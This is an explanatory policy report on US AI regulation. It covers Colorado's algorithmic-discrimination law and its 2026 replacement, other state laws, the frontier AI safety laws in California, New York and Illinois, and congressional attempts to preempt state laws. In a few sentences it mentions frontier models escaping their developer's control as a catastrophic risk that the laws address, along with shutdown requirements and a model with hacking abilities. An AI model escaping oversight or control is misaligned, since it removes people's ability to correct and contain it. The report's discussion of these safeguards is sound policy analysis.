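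### Does executive action replace a law or prepare for one?

If companies already test their models and hire auditors, members of Congress may feel less need to cast a difficult vote. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made a version of this argument in support of voluntary testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a Commerce Department center test models before release, and the institute argued that sharing new models a few weeks early would need no new legislation. It also warned that a mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool.

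But executive action explains little of the Algorithmic Accountability Act's failure. The bill had already stalled twice before Biden signed his order. It did no better after Trump revoked the order, although Republicans controlled the committees by then.

There is better evidence that executive practice can become law, at least for the government's own software. Trump ordered agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress made this a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act two years later. The inventories continued after the change of president in 2025.

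Congress has not yet written into statute a duty that the executive branch placed on private AI developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the frontier AI bills now before Congress, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

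Unpredictable executive action may also increase the demand for a statute. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy by August. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Companies might welcome clear rules after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own market overnight. But Just Security argued that large companies with good access to the White House may gain more from informal deals than from a law.

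The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The deadline is in mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

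## What did the states enact instead, and what happened to Colorado's law?

Colorado enacted the closest state equivalent of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2024, but its legislature replaced the law in May 2026 before anyone had enforced it. Under the replacement, companies must tell people when software helped to reject them, but they no longer have to study whether the software is biased. Elsewhere, governors vetoed similar bills and legislatures narrowed them. In the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. Like Colorado's new law, these mostly require companies to disclose information, which seems to be a large part of why they passed.

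### Colorado's 2024 law

State Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 24-205 in April 2024. It passed its first committee on a 3–2 party-line vote, and Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on May 17.

The law covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. These were decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The list closely resembles the federal bill's list of critical decisions, but adds insurance and government services and leaves out utilities and family planning.

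Colorado's law required both the developer of a system and the company using it (the deployer) to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unintended discrimination. The federal bill has no such general duty.

The law gave developers and deployers separate duties. A developer had to tell its customers what the system was for, what data it was trained on, how the developer had tested it and what could go wrong. It also had to publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it learned that a system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the state attorney general and its customers.

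A deployer had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment every year, and tell people that it was using the system. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain why, let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip several of these tasks if they did not train the system on their own data.

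Under Colorado's law, a company that completed the required tasks was presumed to have used reasonable care, which gave it a legal defense. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Like the federal bill, it gave individuals no right to sue.

### Two years of attempted repairs

When Polis signed the law, he wrote to legislators that he worried about its effect on the technology industry and objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. He asked them to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Federal job discrimination law also covers unintended effects, so Colorado's law was less unusual than his objection made it sound.

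Within weeks, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser publicly committed to revising the law. In April 2025, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced a bill to delay it, narrow its scope and exempt more small companies. Consumer groups and industry could not agree, and the bill did not advance. Several Democrats then tried to add a simple delay to another bill at the end of the session, but Titone blocked them with a filibuster.

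Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with the state budget, and legislators considered two rival rewrites:

- Rodriguez's bill would have let rejected people ask for a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. It would also have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so that a successful plaintiff could collect the full award from either. Consumer and labor groups supported it, and business associations opposed the liability rule.
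- A House bill with sponsors from both parties would have reduced the requirements and made clear that only the attorney general could sue. Technology and business groups supported it, while its opponents objected to the limit on lawsuits.

Legislators gave up on both and turned Rodriguez's bill into a delay until June 30, 2026.

This dispute between developers and deployers also divided business groups in Washington, but companies would face no new duties if Congress did nothing. Colorado's law would take effect on a set date unless legislators acted, so its opponents had to keep negotiating.

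### The lawsuit

In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up produced another framework. It replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing harm with notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the framework.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser on April 9. It argued that the 2024 law violated the First Amendment by pushing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also made claims about interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, which Bloomberg Government described as the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation.

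The Justice Department made two equal-protection arguments, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that the law compelled companies to discriminate, because a company that found unequal results would feel pressure to adjust its system by race or sex until the results were equal. It also argued that the law permitted some discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department (2026) called such requirements "woke DEI ideology".

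The first argument is the more serious threat to laws of this kind, because it would apply to almost any requirement to reduce unequal results, including the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act. But the Colorado law required reasonable care, not equal results. A lender can often reduce a gap in results by removing a poor variable or finding better data, without treating any applicant differently because of race. The second argument challenged an exemption that legislators could have deleted. No court has ruled on either argument.

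Weiser, the state's attorney general, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause rather than defending the law while legislators were rewriting it. A magistrate judge granted the pause on April 27.

The lawsuit added to existing pressure to scale back the law. Polis had asked for changes in 2024, and his working group had proposed removing the bias audits before xAI sued.

### The replacement

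Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, four days after the pause. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The bill's lead sponsors were Democrats, but several Republican senators joined them. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the original law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

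On its face, Colorado's 2024 law came into force on June 30, 2026, and has been on the books since, because the repeal in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, nonetheless described the law as never implemented. It has had no practical force, because the court order bars Weiser from punishing violations from this period. Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

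The new law removes the two parts that most resembled the federal bill. It has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) pointed out, and no impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted. It keeps most of what the original law gave to individuals:

| | Federal bill, 2025 | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
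|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent or reduce discrimination | Try to reduce harm the company finds | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports to officials | Before launch and every year | After discovering discrimination | None |
| Tell people software is involved | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a rejection | No | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
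| Correct data and ask for human review | No | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| Small companies | Mostly exempt | Partly exempt | Covered |
| New right to sue | No | No | No |

The online lender described earlier used software that approved Black applicants at 0.7 times the rate of white applicants. Colorado's new law, unlike the federal bill, does not require the lender to look for such a gap. But the lender must post a notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part the software played. It can combine this explanation with the rejection notice that federal credit law already requires. The applicant can then correct false information and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

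These rights help people whose files contain mistakes, but they are much less useful against bias, because an applicant with entirely accurate data cannot tell from one rejection how the software treats everyone else. The law also doesn't let people correct a score or prediction. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the software, but a company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

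### Coverage and liability

The 2026 law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not by itself exempt an employer. The main weakness of New York City's law on hiring software is that employers can avoid it this way.

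The law also excludes spreadsheets that people analyze and that use no machine learning, so Colorado settled one of the old complaints about the federal bill's definition. It excludes advertising and search too, so a company that steers job ads away from women would have no duties under it. Most health care providers and many insurers are exempt in their main business because other rules apply to them, but the law does cover them when they hire staff.

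The law also addresses how to divide liability between developers and deployers, the question that had stalled the 2025 talks. If someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination law over a decision that software influenced, the court assigns each company its share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

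This would help someone like Derek Mobley, the job applicant suing Workday, because Colorado's text says directly that a developer "may be held liable". But a plaintiff would still have to prove discrimination, and the new law does not require the company to collect the evidence.

### Can anyone enforce it?

The attorney general alone enforces the notice and review duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needed 0.4 of an extra employee, whereas the federal bill would have given the FTC 75 new positions. Starting in January 2028, Colorado must report how many cases it brings and how many companies receive only a warning.

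The court's pause may delay enforcement further. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the pause covers any law that replaced the original during the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser cannot punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. If Weiser adopted the rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file, and the judge would have no deadline to rule. Companies will therefore have duties from January 1 but will probably face no state penalties for the first weeks or months.

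Weiser must adopt the rules by January 1, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The August 11 draft set standards for when software materially influences a decision, what a rejection notice must contain and what counts as meaningful human review, Byte Back (2026) reported. The draft also extended duties to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the final user.

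### What did lobbying change?

More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Colorado's legislation, by Axios's count. The technology industry was divided. IBM and Microsoft generally supported the 2024 law but wanted narrower wording, much as BSA and IBM had accepted impact assessments in Washington. Local technology and business associations opposed it most strongly. The Colorado Technology Association, with more than 300 member companies, called it vague and very broad. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that people cannot always tell what caused a discriminatory result or who was responsible.

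Consumer groups, privacy groups and unions supported the law but wanted independent audits, stronger enforcement and fewer exemptions. They included Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the AFL-CIO.

Businesses got most of what they wanted in 2026. Colorado legislators removed the duty of care, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and they did not revive joint liability. Consumer groups kept the notices, explanations and appeals. Legislators also removed the exemption for small deployers. Concern for small companies had been one of the main reasons for revising the law, but the exemption was less necessary once the costly duties were gone.

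The sequence of events in Colorado is good evidence that business opposition mattered, and it is stronger than the evidence for the federal bill, which no committee ever amended. But lobbyists were pushing in a direction the governor already favored. A different governor might have defended the law, or at least not called a special session to weaken it.

Business groups told Weiser at a hearing on October 26 that the draft rules could conflict with other laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*,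 objected that such a statement would not bind the department later. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules the same day.

### Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas

In early 2025, Virginia's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 law. It imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, arguing that existing laws protected people from discrimination and that the bill would burden small companies and startups in particular.

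In 2024, Connecticut's Senate voted 24 to 12 for a broad AI bill by James Maroney, a Democrat. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed it, and the House did not vote on it. Maroney narrowed the bill, and the Senate passed it 32 to 4 in 2025, but the House again did not take it up. Connecticut later enacted a different package, the CART Act, whose first requirements took effect on October 1, 2026. One of them requires employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

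Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act in August 2024. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring, promotion or firing if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for one. They must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI. People can bring complaints under the act's existing procedures, which can lead to a lawsuit.

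Illinois is the main exception to the pattern of retreat. Its law bans unintentional discrimination, lets people sue and remains in force. But it covers only employment and does not require impact assessments. Illinois employers already had to avoid discrimination, so legislators were mostly confirming that an old rule applied to new software.

Texas considered a bill much like Colorado's but enacted a far narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A hiring tool that ranks women lower because it learned from past hires would not violate the law unless someone intended that result.

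### California's two sets of rules

California regulated automated decisions through agency rules instead of a new statute. Its privacy agency finished rules in 2025 under the privacy law that voters strengthened in 2020. The duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. They apply to companies with annual revenue above about $28 million, companies with data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, and some others.

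The rules give people notice, information about how the system reached its result and, in many cases, a right to opt out or appeal to a human. They cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply to a company if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan called this a relatively high bar. The agency had proposed a wider definition that included software that merely assisted people, but narrowed it after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected.

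The same package requires companies to assess privacy risks before they use such software for significant decisions, and to send the agency a summary. Of the surviving requirements, this is the closest to the federal bill's impact assessment, though it implements a privacy law and does not require companies to test for unequal results.

California's Civil Rights Council confirmed in 2025 that the state's job discrimination law covers automated tools. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. Employers may therefore want to test for their own protection, but no rule requires them to.

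California legislators found it harder to go further by statute. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. Two weeks earlier he had signed the country's first frontier AI safety law.

### The three frontier laws

That law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, and how they would respond. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it.

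Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who warn officials about catastrophic risks are protected from retaliation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

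Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first for any state.

Like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, none of these laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a product.

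### Why did these laws pass?

The most obvious difference is how many companies had to comply. Perhaps ten developers in the world are large enough for the main duties in California's law to apply to them. Colorado's 2024 law covered every sizable employer, lender, landlord, insurer and hospital in the state that used the software, and these businesses have local employees and local legislators. This fits the lobbying in Colorado, where local associations fought harder than IBM and Microsoft did.

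But covering few companies was not enough to get a bill enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected, among other reasons, that the bill regulated models based on their size and not on whether people used them for critical decisions, as Colorado's law did.

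New York's bill also lost its strongest provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's.

So the states weakened frontier bills too, and they did it in much the same way as Colorado. The table separates duties to prevent harm from duties that mainly involve disclosing information:

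| State bill | Subject | Main duty | Companies covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | Decisions about people | Prevent harm | Many | Replaced before enforcement |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Frontier AI | Prevent harm | Few | Vetoed |
| Illinois employment law, 2024 | Decisions about workers | Prevent harm | Many | In force |
| Virginia bill, 2025 | Decisions about people | Prevent harm | Many | Vetoed |
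| Texas law, 2025 | Mainly intentional misuse | Prevent harm | Many | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, first version, 2025 | Frontier AI | Prevent harm | Few | Rewritten |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier AI | Disclose | Few | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Frontier AI | Disclose | Few | Law, from 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | Decisions about people | Disclose | Many | Law, from 2027 |
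| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Frontier AI | Disclose, with audits | Few | Law, from 2027 |

All four bills that mainly required disclosure became law, while only two of the six that required companies to prevent harm survived as written. Both of those mostly restated obligations that companies already had. The table somewhat overstates this difference because it contains only prominent bills, and plenty of disclosure bills die unnoticed in state legislatures. But it shows that a bill's subject matters less than it first appears. Colorado's disclosure law covers far more companies than any frontier law, and it passed the Senate with one vote against.

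Disclosure also added little burden for frontier developers because most had already promised it. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and several had done so before California required it. A law mainly prevents these companies from stopping and makes their competitors publish too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though other companies and trade groups would have preferred a single federal rule. Few employers in Colorado were already writing yearly impact assessments, so Colorado's law would have been a much larger burden for them.

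The identity of the opponents is a less convincing explanation. Frontier developers and their investors are much richer than Colorado's business associations, and they spent heavily in the campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Fear of private lawsuits explains even less, because only officials could have enforced Colorado's 2024 law and Virginia's bill, and only officials can impose the penalties in the frontier laws.

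Republicans and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's discrimination law as a diversity policy, an objection that does not apply to frontier safety rules such as a requirement to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But that attack came mostly from Washington. In Colorado, a Democratic governor and the companies that would have had to follow the law were the first to ask for a weaker one.

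Public alarm may have helped, but the timing limits how much it can explain. California and New York acted in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Illinois acted three months after the announcement and was the only state to require outside audits, which companies had not generally accepted at the time.

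## Why did Congress try to block state AI laws, and why did that stall too?

In 2025 Republican leaders tried twice to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They offered almost no federal rules in exchange, and both attempts failed because members of both parties objected. President Trump then targeted the state laws with an executive order, which had little visible result by the spring of 2026. Later that year, negotiators tried to trade preemption of state laws for federal safety rules, but the main bills now before Congress would keep stronger state laws in force.

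### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to that year's large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The same committee had never voted on Clarke's bill to regulate such systems.

The moratorium exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and criminal laws. For example, a rejected borrower in Colorado could still have sued a lender under the state's ordinary discrimination law. But Colorado could not have made the lender test its software or tell applicants about it.

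The moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*), leaving companies with no new federal duties.

The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on May 22. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, which was a few paragraphs in a bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which could have defeated the bill.

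### What the budget route allows

Supporters chose this bill because it used budget reconciliation. Senate rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

In return, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

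A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken this rule, so in June Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. The bill would add $500 million to a $42 billion program that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, and states that wanted a share of the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The parliamentarian accepted this but asked Cruz to clarify that the condition did not apply to the original $42 billion. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put that money at risk.

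The difference mattered because $500 million averages $10 million per state. California could easily have given up that much to keep its AI laws, but few states could have given up their share of $42 billion. The narrow reading was safer under the Byrd rule, but it gave states much less reason to comply.

### From a compromise to 99–1

By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had come out against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had reason to oppose it because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

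On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But such a law would be exempt only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company that found a child safety law expensive could have argued in court that the law was not exempt.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own, such as her Kids Online Safety Act. She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

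Opposition to the moratorium was smaller than the vote count suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for removal, only four Republicans had to join them. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had said they would. The filibuster cannot explain this defeat, because the moratorium's supporters had deliberately chosen the main procedure that avoids it.

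In November, Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill instead. Senators can filibuster that bill, so it needed Democratic votes, and several prominent Republicans also objected. Supporters still had not agreed on a federal standard to replace the state laws. Scalise gave up in early December, and the defense bill passed without preemption.

### The December 2025 order

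On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal officials to act against state laws until Congress wrote one. The president cannot override a state law by order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point and that the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable". The order instead relied on lawsuits, federal money and agencies' existing powers.

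Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that three of the main steps were more than a month late:

| Step in the order | Deadline | Status in late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Not published |
| Broadband funding conditions | March 11 | Not announced |
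| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Promised "very soon" |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Proposal for Congress | None | Published in March |

The funding condition applied only to states whose laws were on the Commerce list, so no state could lose money under it until the list existed. It covered the money left in the broadband program after states had paid to build their networks. The order also directed every agency to consider whether it could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. Congress controls federal spending, so states could challenge conditions it had not authorized.

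The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs". The administration argues that a state discrimination law, for example, requires deception if it pressures a company to alter an accurate prediction. The FTC's task was legally ambitious because the ban does not mention AI or expressly override state law, and an FTC policy statement would not bind the courts.

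Of the order's parts, only the task force was set up quickly. The Justice Department memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated the attorney general's backing for the order's two main legal grounds, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce and that existing federal rules override them. But when the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, it argued equal protection instead. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that the department's complaint did not discuss effects on other states and that its announcement did not mention the task force. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

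The department may have avoided the commerce argument because it is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. No court ruled on the equal protection argument, because Colorado replaced its law first.

The order said the proposal for Congress should leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and rules on states' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposal, not to the lawsuits or funding conditions. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target child safety laws. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the exceptions "hollow carveouts".

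Informal pressure may have worked better than the order. Axios reported that the White House was pressing for changes to AI bills it disliked in Republican-led states. It had less influence in other states, and Illinois enacted its frontier law seven months after Trump signed the order.

### From the March framework to the June draft

In March 2026, the White House released the four-page proposal that the order had called for. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as control over data center locations and their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

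Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model with unusual hacking abilities. In June, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to meet federal requirements, including outside audits.

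Trahan's office sorted the affected state laws into three groups in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026):

- The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so that similar duties applied nationally and state attorneys general could help enforce them.
- It would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images and sound.
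- It would preserve laws on how people use AI, as well as general laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy.

Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, the state could no longer enforce its own version or make it stricter.

The draft might also have overridden more than its sponsors said. It defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just its wording. He cited a 2012 Supreme Court case about a law that lets only the federal government regulate slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, if companies that run children's chatbots could comply with a state rule only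 by retraining the model, a court could treat the rule as regulating development.

On this reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Texas's AI law, Colorado's new law and some of California's rules on automated decisions. He may be right about Texas's law, which bans developing AI for certain purposes. Colorado's law is a weaker example because most of its duties fall on the lender or employer using the software, and the draft's sponsors said they meant to preserve such laws.

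Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded the Public First network, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake". He objected that it would make the current state rules the maximum instead of the minimum. Bullock thought most AI safety groups would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly overridden only the three frontier laws.

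### The later bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft, then introduced the part on AI developers in late July as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. This won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Others still objected, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill continued to override state safeguards.

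In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger version of the same trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that their draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws it would affect.

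In September, Cantwell publicly raised concerns about the talks, as senators disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar had said the negotiations had stopped. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

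The three main frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, according to the survey by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Trahan offered preemption in June, but Democrats now have less reason to offer it because they will control both chambers from January.

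### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially startups that cannot afford a lawyer for each state. A good example, from Trahan's office, is California's law on training data, which applies to small developers as well as to OpenAI because it has no size threshold.

The argument is weaker for the frontier laws. Their main duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. Where the laws differ, such as on how quickly to report a serious incident, a company can usually follow the strictest one. State rules on automated decisions vary much more, but the June draft would have left most of them in place, if its sponsors read it correctly.

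A better argument is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California regulates the training, it affects customers in Texas who have no vote in California. A rule about the notice a lender sends to a rejected borrower in Denver doesn't affect people in other states in this way. This argument therefore supports the June draft, which was about developing models, better than it supports the 2025 moratorium, which would also have stopped states from regulating local uses.

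The federal government also has more expertise and money than any state. Illinois requires yearly audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects companies to favor lenient auditors because the state has no clear power to write detailed rules. xAI complied with California's frontier AI law by publishing what Bullock called a "barebones" safety framework. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have licensed auditors and set minimum standards for the frameworks. Those powers are a strong reason to pass a federal law, but Congress could grant them and still let states go further.

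### The case for leaving state laws in force

Opponents of preemption point out that Congress has not enacted duties comparable to those in state laws. If it overrides state laws before federal rules are ready, nobody regulates the companies in the meantime. The moratorium would have left that gap open for ten years.

States also try out rules before Congress has to choose one. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied California's frontier law almost word for word. Colorado's 2024 law was an experiment that failed, and a national version would probably have been harder to undo.

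The harm from preemption also depends on which laws states would otherwise have passed. Bullock worried less about existing laws than about those that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI will probably be more capable and its risks harder to deny. Trahan's office replied that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject. But a future Congress might extend the freeze, and it could be slow to strengthen the federal rules. Californians had made a similar objection to the 2022 privacy bill.

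### Who could block what

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety duties in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Passed the House |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took the money | None | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
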